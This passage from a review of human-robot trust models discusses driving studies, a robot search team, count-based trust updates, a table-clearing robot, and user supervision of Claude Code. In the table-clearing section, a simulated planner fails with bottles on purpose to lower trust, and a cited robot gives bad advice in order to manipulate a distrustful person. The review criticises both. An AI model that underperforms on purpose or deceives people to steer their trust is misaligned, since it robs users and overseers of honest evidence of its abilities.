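| 15 | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.75) |
| 30 | 0.67 (0.74) | 0.71 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.76) |
| 45 | 0.68 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.90) |
| 60 | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.80) | 0.82 (0.87) |

Sets had the highest mean at every horizon. But at 15 and 30 seconds their mean was only very slightly higher than the particle filter's, and their median was no higher. Their advantage was clearer at 45 and 60 seconds. Scores varied greatly between drivers, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.27, and the paper reports no significance test.

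Both the sets and the particle filter predict better further ahead, although forecasts normally get worse at longer horizons. Jeevanandam and Jain credit the accumulated history of the driver's choices. The open-loop results suggest another reason. Those predictions are the same at every horizon, so their median score should not change if the scoring always covers the same seconds, yet it rises from 0.73 to 0.82. A 60-second prediction can cover only the part of the test that begins a minute after the first estimate, and that part may have been easier to predict.

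### When sets are preferable to probabilities

Jeevanandam and Jain argue that sets suit this problem because each driver supplies too little data to determine how the errors are distributed, and because many influences on a driver's state are not measured. They attribute the particle filter's weaker results at long horizons to its assumption of Gaussian noise.

The assumption that errors are independent from one second to the next may matter more. In the earlier example, trust could change by up to 0.002 per second for unknown reasons. The set includes the case where all of these changes go in the same direction, so even if trust is known exactly at the start, the interval extends 0.09 either way after a minute. In a particle filter whose independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation after a minute is only about 0.012. If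 the driver is becoming tired or has just received bad news, the changes will not cancel out, and the particle filter will greatly understate the uncertainty. A particle filter with longer-lasting noise might avoid this problem while still providing probabilities.

Sets are most useful when a mistake could do serious harm and the designer needs a guarantee for every plausible state. For example, a car could warn early enough for the most trusting driver in the set, without knowing how likely that level of trust is. Sets are less useful for weighing gains against losses, because that requires probabilities. The grocery robot needed a probability of reliance to compare the average points from trying and from asking. Jeevanandam and Jain also needed a probability distribution at the last step, when they made their predictions, so they assumed that every state in a box around the set was equally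 likely.

Limits based on a few ratings are also unreliable. Suppose the errors in a driver's ratings are independent, and eight ratings set the limits and four test them. The largest of the 12 errors is equally likely to occur at any rating, so there is a one-in-three chance that a test error exceeds all eight earlier ones. Wider limits would make this less likely but the sets less informative. Probabilities are better when there is enough data, perhaps from many drivers, to estimate how often errors of each size occur.

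### Taking over from a car that never fails

In both of Jeevanandam and Jain's experiments, the automation could complete the route without error, but participants did not know this. The researchers told them to pay attention and be ready to take control. In the 2025 study, they also promised participants a $5 bonus for avoiding accidents and traffic violations.

Given what the car could do, every time a driver switched the automation off was disuse. Disuse may have contributed to the two drivers' crashes in the later experiment, since they were probably steering at the time if the automation worked as described.

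Switching off the automation was often reasonable given what drivers knew. A driver who started with no opinion about the car and has seen it pass six construction zones without an error should put its chance of success in the next one at 7/8, by the rule used earlier for the grocery robot. A one-in-eight chance of losing the bonus means an average loss of about 60 cents, while taking over requires only a few seconds of steering. A driver confident in their own ability could sensibly take over at every zone, especially if they imagined that the workers were real.

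A driver should become less worried with each construction zone the car passes. The threshold model cannot show this because its coefficients stay the same throughout the drive, so it predicts that the tenth zone pulls trust towards the same low resting level as the first.

Researchers also cannot detect misuse if the car never fails. A driver who left the automation on for the whole route may have watched carefully and judged correctly that the car was driving safely, or may have stopped paying attention. Either way, the driver's reliance and the safe journey would be the same. To tell these drivers apart, researchers would need the car to make occasional errors, as the warning system did in the experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, and see which drivers noticed.

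## A search team of robots: trust that falls and rises at different rates

There is evidence that people lose trust quickly. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, varied how well a robot guided people in a navigation task and found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. Estimates of how easily trust returns differ. Trust in the grocery robot took several successes to recover from one failure, but trust in the driving simulator's warning system recovered much faster from a false alarm.

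The saying combines a claim about size (a failure changes trust more than a success does) with a claim about speed (trust approaches a low resting level faster than a high one). A linear equation with separate pushes for successes and failures can represent the first claim but not the second, because it has only one persistence coefficient.

The obvious remedy is to let the persistence coefficient change too. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) had already made both coefficients depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. Williams and colleagues built their 2025 model around the difference between good and bad performance. They used it to look for different types of supervisor.

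### Searching for thirty survivors

Fifty-one participants each supervised a team of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a 50 km by 50 km region. The robots moved in a ring, and the participant used a slider to set its radius from 1 to 10 km. A wider ring moved faster, so it covered more ground before the fuel ran out. But a narrower ring detected survivors more reliably, because the team's confidence in a detection rose when more than one robot came within 2 km of the survivor. Participants could also earn points by doing two-digit subtractions.

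Changing the radius is not an interruption, because the robots keep searching by themselves. The model includes an equation that predicts the radius from trust, but Williams and colleagues report no results for it, so the study is about trust, not reliance. The model also has no state for how absorbed the supervisor is in the subtractions.

Participants answered a 14-item trust questionnaire before each session, and their average answer set their initial trust on a scale from 0 to 100. During the session they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall counted as 5 points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused. Each person did a one-minute practice and two full sessions. The researchers fitted their models to the first full session and tested them on the second.

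### Two equations and a switch

The model measures the team's performance against what the supervisor might have come to expect:

performance = recent rate of finding survivors − ½ × average rate since the start

The recent rate covers a window of 5 to 120 seconds, and the researchers kept the length that fitted best. Suppose the team has found 15 of the 30 survivors after 300 seconds. Half the average rate is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 300, or 0.00083 of the survivors per second. If the team found three of the 15 in the last 90 seconds, its recent rate is 0.1 / 90 = 0.00111, so performance is positive. If it found only two, the recent rate is 0.00074 and performance is negative.

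The paper describes the second term as the long-run average, but the formula halves it. A team that keeps a steady pace therefore counts as doing better than expected. So does the team in the example that found three survivors, even though it has slowed by a third.

Trust then follows one of two equations, each with its own coefficients:

performance below zero: next trust = a₁ × present trust + b₁ × performance + c₁

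performance zero or above: next trust = a₂ × present trust + b₂ × performance + c₂

Each step lasts one second. Engineers call this model a switched linear system because it always uses a linear equation, but performance determines which one. Within 0.1 points of either end of the scale, the model uses different equations. These reduce the effect of performance to zero at the limit and move trust slightly back towards the middle, so predictions stay between 0 and 100.

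Williams and colleagues also tried a version that used trust from both one and two seconds earlier. This version has two components that fade at different speeds. For every participant, one component lost more than 90% of its size in one second, while the other kept at least 90%. The first fades too quickly to matter, so present trust is enough to predict trust a second later.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers recorded trust. Participants reported changes only occasionally, while the model runs second by second. If the recorded trust stays level between reports, its value one second ago is nearly always the same as its value two seconds ago, so the older value can add very little. These flat stretches would also push the persistence coefficients towards 1, as with the drivers who reported only changes in trust.

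### Ambivalent, pessimistic and optimistic supervisors

To find types of supervisor, the researchers plotted each person as a point whose coordinates were the two persistence coefficients, and used an algorithm that groups nearby points. They settled on three groups because larger numbers produced groups with only one member. The half-lives below follow from the published coefficients:

| Group | Share of participants | Persistence, below / above expectation | Half-life, below / above expectation |
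|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 / 0.997 | 346 s / 231 s |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 / 0.997 | 57 s / 231 s |
| Optimistic | about 8% | 0.996 / 0.971 | 173 s / 24 s |

The percentages do not fit 51 people, but 29, 16 and 4 out of 49 give 59.2%, 32.7% and 8.2%. Two participants are probably missing from the grouping, and the paper does not explain why. The optimistic group is most likely four people, which is too few to establish a type. This kind of algorithm also returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary smoothly from one extreme to the other.

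The pessimistic group seems to match the saying. If a pessimistic supervisor starts with a trust of 92, two minutes of performance below expectation lower it to 81, and two minutes above expectation then raise it only to 84. These figures ignore the size of the performance score, which hardly matters for this group.

But the same coefficients give strange results for someone who starts with less trust. This group's resting level is about 78 when the team performs below expectation and 92 when it performs above. A pessimistic supervisor with a trust of 50 is under both levels, so their trust rises whatever the team does, and it rises faster when the team does badly (14 points in the first minute, compared with 7 when the team does well). In the optimistic group, the resting level above expectation is only about 70, so a supervisor with a trust of 90 would lose about 16 points during a minute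 in which the team just met expectations.

The labels are misleading. Williams and colleagues treat a lower persistence below expectation as "quick to lose", but persistence shows only how fast trust changes, not whether it rises or falls, and they grouped people without using b or c.

The pessimistic group's b is negative in both equations, at −2.72 below expectation and −4.78 above. Taken literally, the more survivors the team finds, the less these supervisors trust it. The effect is tiny, though. Finding one survivor adds 1/30 to the share found, so it contributes a total push of b/30, spread over the window:

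| Group | Push from one survivor, below expectation | Push from one survivor, above expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pessimistic | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Optimistic | 6.7 | 3.8 |

These figures leave out the small rise in the long-run average. They also assume that the share of survivors found runs from 0 to 1, since on a scale of 0 to 100 finding a single survivor would add at least 30 points to an ambivalent supervisor's trust. On this reading, the pessimistic group barely responds to how good the performance is, rather than resenting good performance. Supervisors could see suspected as well as confirmed survivors on the screen, so some may have reacted to possible misses that the performance measure does not count.

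The strange behaviour may also come from averaging. The paper describes each group's coefficients as a weighted average of its members' coefficients, and an equation with averaged coefficients need not behave like any member's equation. If one person has a = 0.98 and c = 1.6 and another has a = 0.998 and c = 0.04, their resting levels are 80 and 20, which average 50. The equation with their average coefficients has a resting level of about 75.

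### Why a group's model can beat a personal one

A group's average model can predict a person better than a model fitted to that person alone, because the personal model depends on a single session, and some of what happened in that session was chance. Suppose the coefficient that matters varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one session estimates a person's coefficient with a typical error of 1. Using the average of 16 members' estimates for any one of them reduces the typical error to about 0.6, which comes mostly from real differences within the group. If the standard deviation were 2 instead, the error from using the average would be about 2.1 and personal models would be better, so grouping helps only if it puts similar people together.

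Williams and colleagues found some signs of this. They calculated the models' mean squared error for each person in the second session, and report the largest value for each type of model. The single model for the whole population had a larger maximum than the personal models or any of the three group models. The pessimistic and optimistic models had smaller maximums than the personal ones. The researchers explain that people responded differently in the two sessions, so a personal model had learned peculiarities of the first session that did not recur.

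The maximum error is a poor basis for this comparison because it reflects only the worst-predicted person, and a small group is less likely to contain that person. If group models and personal models made exactly the same errors, there would still be a 59% chance, with groups of 29, 16 and 4, that the worst-predicted person was in the ambivalent group. Both smaller groups' models would then appear more accurate than the personal models. Comparing the average error for the same people under each model would avoid this problem.

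If people change enough between sessions to make their personal models inaccurate, they may also change groups. The paper does not report whether data from the second session would place them in the same groups. Nor does it compare the switched model with an ordinary linear model fitted to the same data. It shows that the two persistence coefficients often differ, but not that letting them differ improves predictions.

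### Trust as a count of successes and failures

Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang take a different approach to the same asymmetry in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent trust as a beta distribution, a spread of probability over the values from 0 to 1. Two tallies define it, S for good experiences and F for bad ones, and the predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

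trust = S / (S + F)

Each success adds a fixed weight to S, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to F. The starting values of S and F reflect a person's initial attitude, and the larger they are, the more slowly that attitude changes. As S and F grow, the distribution narrows. Trust can never leave the scale, so the model needs no special equations near the ends.

In an illustration, Guo and Yang give successes a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50. With invented tallies, these weights produce:

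| | New supervisor | After 40 successes and 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tallies, S and F | 100 and 50 | 900 and 550 |
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Change after a success | +0.04 | +0.005 |
| Change after a failure | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Failures in a row needed to halve trust | 3 | 29 |

In both columns, a failure changes trust about four times as much as a success does, but both events have far less effect on the experienced supervisor. The linear model of the grocery robot would subtract the same amount for a failure at a given level of trust, regardless of how many trials came before.

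The count model is closer to the switched one than it looks. Writing N for the sum of the two tallies, the update after an event of weight w is:

after a success: next trust = N/(N + w) × present trust + w/(N + w)

after a failure: next trust = N/(N + w) × present trust

These are linear equations with resting levels of 1 and 0. Failures have a larger weight than successes, so their persistence coefficient is lower. For the new supervisor, it is 0.75 for failures and 0.88 for successes. Trust therefore falls faster than it rises. Both coefficients approach 1 as N grows.

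Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones by joystick and also checked the drones' pictures for threats, with an imperfect detector to help them. The detector was 70, 80 or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model started from what it had learned from the other 38. It then received that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. For most people, failures had a larger weight than successes. The typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

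| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.072 |
| Lee and Moray's linear model | 0.101 |
| Optimo, a probabilistic model from 2015 | 0.139 |

The differences are statistically significant, but the test favoured the count-based model. Optimo was designed to use the supervisor's interventions as evidence of trust, and Lee and Moray's equation includes the quality of the joint work. Guo and Yang removed these inputs so that all three models used only the detector's successes and failures. The detector's reliability also stayed the same throughout, which suits a model in which trust settles. Guo and Yang acknowledge that the model assumes the robot's ability stays constant. If a robot breaks after a long good record, a supervisor whose trust followed this model would overtrust it for many trials, as the 29 failures in the table show.

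The model also depends on people continuing to rate their trust. The average error was 0.059 when they gave a rating every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials. Increasing the initial series from 10 to 40 ratings reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068.

### Bayesians, oscillators and disbelievers

Guo and Yang also found three groups of participants. Bayesian decision makers' trust changes roughly as the model predicts and then settles. Oscillators' trust fluctuates widely, and disbelievers' trust stays low throughout. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost all the time.

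Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same groups in a search of 100 simulated houses. A drone advised 45 participants whether a soldier should enter each house directly or send in an armoured robot, which took longer but protected the soldier. Participants could ignore the advice. In the model, advice was a success if following it gave a better immediate result, combining time and the soldier's health, than doing the opposite. The model's average error was 0.127, compared with 0.072 for the drones, even though it was updated with a new rating every five houses. Judging advice is harder than judging a detector, because people may disagree about how much delay to accept for the soldier's safety.

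Finding the three groups twice is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies grouped people by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted them. Oscillators are thus defined as the people the model fails to predict, and they may have little else in common. They might include people who respond strongly to every failure and people who move the slider carelessly.

The disbeliever group has more independent support. In questionnaires before the search, disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups. Bhat and colleagues suggest that such traits could help a system recognise a person's type. Oscillators ended the search more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, but their frustration could be a cause or a result of their changing trust.

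These groups don't correspond to those in the survivor search. A disbeliever who reported no change for a whole session would have a persistence of 1 in both of the switched model's equations, which is close to the middle of the ambivalent group. So would someone who trusted the robots completely throughout. A designer deciding whom to warn about a robot's limits would need to tell these two people apart, but couldn't do so from how quickly their trust changes.

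### Early and late failures

The models also differ over whether the timing of a failure affects final trust. If the new supervisor from the table above sees one failure in 50 trials, trust in the count model drops by 0.17 when the failure comes on the first trial and by only 0.04 when it comes on the last. Trust still ends at 0.92 in both cases, because the final counts of successes and failures are the same. In a linear model with the grocery robot's persistence of 0.92, less than 2% of the effect of a failure on the first trial remains at the end, while a failure on the last trial has its full effect on the final rating.

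A questionnaire given after the run would miss most of the damage from an early failure, even though the supervisor may have relied on the robot less for much of the run. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that measured trust while people worked with a robot. When the robot became unreliable early in a run, trust fell, but measures taken after the run hid the loss. Trust also had inertia, as a persistence coefficient near 1 would produce. The experiment does not establish that early failures do the most lasting harm.

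The 2013 experiment also varied whether participants received feedback about the robot's confidence. The feedback changed how they divided control with the robot, independently of their trust, so a model that predicts reliance from trust alone would not predict that change.

In an earlier experiment, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*) placed periods of low reliability at different points in the run. These drops affected participants' trust, when they switched the robot's autonomy on and off, and how well they thought they had performed. Trust was more closely related to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. Neither the switched model nor the count model has a term for the supervisor's own actions. This matters in the survivor search because the number of survivors found depends partly on the radius the supervisor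 chose. A supervisor who set the ring too wide might blame themselves for the missed survivors and trust the robots as much as before.

Comparing final ratings after equal early and late drops in reliability would help choose between the linear and count models. The linear model predicts a lower final rating after a late drop than after an early one, while the count model predicts no difference. The experimenter would have to keep supervisors from taking over, so that everyone saw the same number of successes and failures.

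## When more trust makes a team worse: calibration and the table-clearing robot

A model can predict a supervisor's trust accurately without showing whether that trust is warranted. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had to consider both questions in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, because their robot planned its actions around its human partner's trust. In their experiments, the robot never failed, but people doubted it. They also simulated a robot that would probably fail, where the danger was that a person would trust it too much.

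### Clearing the table

A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one object at a time. When it reaches for an object, the person can let it carry on or step in and move the object themselves. The points depend on the object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Relying pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
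| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

If the robot succeeds with probability p, relying on it with the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The threshold for the grocery robot was 4/7.

To fit their model, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and used the data from 222. Participants watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and answered four questions about their trust after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other. In the fitted trust equation, successes raised trust and failures lowered it, especially when trust was high. When participants stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

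The model of people's decisions has three parts:

belief in success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γ × trust + η)))

expected points = belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure

probability of reliance = 1 / (1 + e^(−expected points))

Each object has its own γ and η. Suppose someone's belief in success falls from 0.9 to 0.6. With the glass, the expected points fall from 1.8 to −1.8 and the probability of reliance from 0.86 to 0.14. With a bottle, the probability of reliance falls only from 0.71 to 0.65. Trust therefore matters most for the glass. Oddly, under this formula, someone certain of success with a bottle still steps in 27% of the time, although they have nothing to lose by waiting.

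Including trust improved the fit only a little. The log-likelihood rose from −156.4 to −153.4, which makes the data about 20 times as probable, but the model with trust has at least three more parameters. By the usual likelihood-ratio test, chance alone would produce a gain this large about 11% of the time, though this figure is rough because Chen and colleagues fitted the models by Bayesian sampling.

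### Bottles first, glass last

The researchers then compared a robot that used this model with a "myopic" one that ignored trust. The myopic robot took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot took the bottles first and the glass last. People are least likely to step in over a bottle, and an interruption there loses only 1 point. Each success raises trust, so people are more willing to leave the glass to the robot at the end.

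Both robots always succeeded, so every interruption lost points. The trust-aware robot scored higher in both experiments:

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Fewer interruptions with the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interruptions with the glass | 31% | 71% |
| p-value for the difference in score | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The test statistics imply a difference in score of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot, though only ten people worked with each real robot.

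Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success raises trust more than a late one, so people who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust and balanced out those who stepped in. The better score required people to have seen some successes before the robot reached for the glass, but it did not require more trust on average. A robot with a fixed instruction to start with the safest objects would probably have done about as well, so the experiments are better evidence for using that order than for estimating trust.

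### When the robot will probably drop the glass

If the robot instead fails with the glass 90% of the time, relying on it is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, and the team does better if the person steps in. When Chen and colleagues gave the planner this failure rate, the robot reached for the glass first, before any successes could raise the person's trust.

Next, they allowed the simulated robot to fail on purpose. It began with the can, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it carry on, it failed with the bottles to lower their trust before reaching for the glass. If the person stepped in over the can, their trust was already low enough that the robot didn't need to fail.

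The planner produced this behaviour after the researchers also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. At the lower reward, failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, while an interruption at the glass saves 7.8 points. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make that interruption about 12 percentage points more likely. At the original reward, they would have to make it 38 percentage points more likely.

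High trust is valuable only when the team gains from relying on the robot. A robot that planned to maximise trust did worse, averaging −1.65 points compared with −1.36. It also reached for the glass early, when people were most likely to step in before they could see it fail. But it did nothing to lower the trust of people who already trusted it too much, and they let it break the glass.

The result comes from 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, and Chen and colleagues did not test the deliberate failures on people. The difference of 0.29 points is highly statistically significant because there were so many runs, but it is only about 6% of the standard deviation between runs. The problem is also artificial, because the robot had to attempt every object and could not speak, so it could not ask for help as the grocery robot did. If the person took the glass when asked, the team could earn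 up to 2.9 points from the other objects, and the robot would have no reason to drop any bottles.

### What calibrated trust requires

Chen and colleagues say that their robot calibrates trust to match its capabilities. Lee and See's standard is higher, because it requires trust not only to be at the right level but also to change enough when capability changes (resolution), and to be specific to the function the automation is performing (functional specificity) and to the moment (temporal specificity).

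The grocery robot succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones. A supervisor who expects 86% of both to succeed is right on average if easy and hard attempts are equally common, but has poor resolution. One who expects 72% of easy attempts and 50% of hard ones to succeed gets the difference right but underestimates both. The second mistake is worse here because 50% is below the 57% break-even point, which would lead this supervisor to interrupt hard attempts needlessly. If the gripper breaks and a supervisor's expectations don't change, that supervisor's trust lacks temporal specificity.

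The simulated robot was good with bottles and bad with the glass, so an ideally calibrated person would leave it the bottles and take the glass themselves. When the robot deliberately drops bottles, the person becomes more likely to take the glass but underestimates how well the robot handles bottles. The model treats trust as a single number for the whole robot, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

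Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They also report that a small unpredictable fault can lower trust more than a large constant one. This is sensible because operators can learn to compensate for a constant error. A success rate alone therefore does not describe what the automation can do for them.

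Trusting people can also be well calibrated. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this needs investigation. They advise engineers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

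### Counting both kinds of error

If misuse and disuse are the outward signs of poor calibration, as Kraus proposes, researchers can count the failures a supervisor let happen (misuse) and the interrupted attempts that would have succeeded (disuse). Suppose three supervisors each watch the grocery robot make 100 hard attempts, of which 75 would succeed and 25 would fail without intervention. Ana interrupts 20 attempts at random. Ben also interrupts 20, but he can sometimes tell when an attempt will fail. Cleo never interrupts.

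| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures let happen | 20 | 11 | 25 |
| Failures prevented | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Needless interruptions | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Points lost compared with perfect foresight | 125 | 62 | 100 |

Letting the robot fail loses 4 points that an interruption would have saved, and interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded loses 3. Ana and Ben have the same interruption rate and might give the same trust ratings. But Ben stops 56% of the attempts that would fail and only 8% of those that would succeed, while Ana stops 20% of both. The gap between a supervisor's two percentages measures how well they tell good attempts from bad ones. Calculating this gap separately for easy and hard objects, or before and after a fault, would help measure specificity.

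Cleo lets every failure happen and still loses fewer points than Ana. Someone who cannot foresee which attempts will fail should rely on a robot that succeeds 75% of the time, so the 25 failures Cleo allows are bad luck rather than misuse. The number of failures is therefore meaningful only when compared with what the best available rule would have achieved.

Needless interruptions are harder to count, because nobody sees how an interrupted attempt would have turned out. Researchers who know the robot's success rate can estimate the number for a group of supervisors. In the single-task grocery study by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot made about 663 hard attempts and supervisors interrupted about 123. Without interruptions, it should have succeeded about 497 times, so the number of needless interruptions is roughly 497 minus the recorded successes. This estimate should be about 92 if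 supervisors interrupted without any foresight, and zero if they stopped only attempts that were about to fail. Chance would shift it by about 11, which is small enough to tell these cases apart. The method is too imprecise for one supervisor with 20 hard attempts, because the chance error is about 2 and supervisors averaged at most 3 needless interruptions each. A simulator could provide the exact count by fixing each outcome in advance and recording it even when the supervisor interrupts.

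### Which experiments measured calibration

Applied to the earlier experiments, the test gives:

| Experiment | Failures that people let happen | Needless interruptions | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table clearing | None, as the robot never failed | Every interruption | Disuse, trust and score |
| Grocery robot, one or two tasks | Visible | Hidden | Trust, interruptions and score |
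| Automated cars that never failed | None | Every switch to manual driving | Disuse, trust and perceived risk |
| Engine monitoring, 1993 | Visible | Not possible | Missed failures |
| Displays of 70, 85 and 95% reliability | Visible | Not possible | Missed failures and where people looked |
| Survivor search by Williams and colleagues | Not possible | Not possible | Trust |

None of them gives both counts. The display experiment comes closest to testing calibration in Lee and See's sense, because it compared people's behaviour with three known levels of reliability. People looked at all three displays about equally, so their monitoring was not specific to the display. The table-clearing experiments show that people interrupted less when relying on the robot was justified, but they don't show that people would have interrupted when it wasn't.

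Two studies from 2026 measure calibration more directly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) fixes an AI system's accuracy in each of three tasks and studies what people believe about its performance. Researchers can compare these beliefs directly with the system's actual accuracy, although the beliefs underlie trust and are not trust itself.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that labels people's trust as too high, well calibrated or too low at each step as they use AI tools for hiring, finance and law. Experts were well calibrated in 35 of 84 steps and non-experts in 6 of 60. The testbed labels trust "too low" at the start of every session, which makes people with short sessions look more distrustful. The labels also depend on thresholds that the researchers set separately for each field.

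### Should a robot manage its supervisor's trust?

The table-clearing experiments make a good practical case for it, since people stopped interrupting a robot that needed no help. A robot also can't avoid influencing trust, because it has to pick up some object first. A designer who ignores how that choice affects trust may end up with the myopic robot.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied how much information a decision aid gave its users in order to influence their trust. They modelled users' trust and workload from behavioural data, then compared three policies for adjusting this transparency against an aid that did not adapt. They report that adjusting transparency as the user's state changes can optimise the team's performance. More information helps people check advice but takes effort to read, so an aid might show more to someone who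 accepts its advice too readily and less to someone who is overloaded.

One objection is that a system can raise trust without becoming more capable. Supervisors rated their trust in the trust-aware grocery robot a point higher than in the comparison robot, although it was no better at picking up hard objects. Because it asked for help with some of these objects, it was reasonable to trust its overall conduct more, but not its ability to pick them up.

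Other methods have no such defence. Lee and See describe research in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) found from two studies of recommendation systems, each with more than 500 people, that explanations and user control could lead to overtrust. Lower reliability reduced the problem by leaving people to use their own judgement, but making a system worse to keep its users alert has the same drawback as dropping the bottles. Lee and See describe a less wasteful remedy. In a flight simulation, people who monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes became substantially better at catching the automation's failures afterwards.

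A second objection is manipulation. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work in which a distrustful person might ignore a robot's advice or do the opposite. If the robot expects the person to do the opposite, it can get them to act correctly by giving bad advice. According to *ToP-ToM*, such planning can lead to manipulative behaviour that harms the relationship in the long run.

Deliberate failure has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them and judge it mainly by its apparent ability. The policy works only while that assumption holds, because once people learn that the robot sometimes drops things on purpose, they can no longer infer from a dropped bottle that it is bad at its job.

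A useful test for a method of calibrating trust is whether it would still work if the robot announced it. Asking for help and starting with the bottles both pass, but dropping the bottles on purpose fails. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a definition that supports this distinction: trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A person who distrusts the robot with the glass because it faked a failure has reached the right conclusion, but the robot's actual trustworthiness didn't cause it.

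Even honest methods can lead to misuse if the robot is wrong about its own ability. Suppose the planner assumes a 95% success rate with the glass, but the true rate is 60%. The robot will build up trust with the bottles and then reach for the glass. The team will lose an average of 1.8 points each time a person relies on it to do so. The myopic robot would lose less, because more people would stop it. A robot that manages trust therefore needs good evidence of its success rate for each kind of object. The table-clearing model assumes that those rates are known and constant.

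### Whether trust is the right thing to measure

Some critics doubt that trust is worth modelling. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. Trust can't explain how often people follow the predictions if it is only another name for that count.

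Questionnaires avoid this circularity but have other problems. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that many studies ask for a single overall rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues that most trust measures depend on context, which makes it hard to compare a rating of 7 for a table-clearing robot with a rating of 7 for a car.

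Measuring trust separately from reliance is still useful in practice. A supervisor might leave a failing robot alone because they trust it or because they are too busy to look. Better information might help in the first case, but a supervisor who is too busy needs a lighter workload. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure of trust that doesn't depend on reliance.

In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) review research on trust in light of increasingly capable automation and flatter organisations. They argue that designers should make automation responsive to people instead of aiming for a particular level of trust. A responsive table-clearing robot might notice a hand moving towards the glass, stop, and let the person take it, without first estimating their trust. But a robot that is too responsive, giving way to every nervous gesture, would leave the person doing work it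 could have done. Counting failures and needless interruptions would reveal this problem too, even if nobody had measured trust.

### Supervising software agents

People now supervise software agents as well as robots, and records of that work show how supervisors behave outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running code. At the time of the study, the default was for users to approve each action before the agent took it. They could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

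Experienced users chose full automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), and more experienced users about 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article about the study, plays down the rise in interruptions by claiming in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, although even experienced users let more than nine in ten turns run without interrupting.

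In the reliance models fitted to the grocery robot, higher trust makes interruption less likely. If experience only raised trust, experienced users should have approved more actions automatically and interrupted less often. Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, and so seldom needs to interrupt.

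This change could account for the whole pattern. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%, although nobody has become more likely to interrupt in either mode. A model with a single trust state could reproduce this only if trust determined how people supervise and that choice then affected how likely they were to interrupt.

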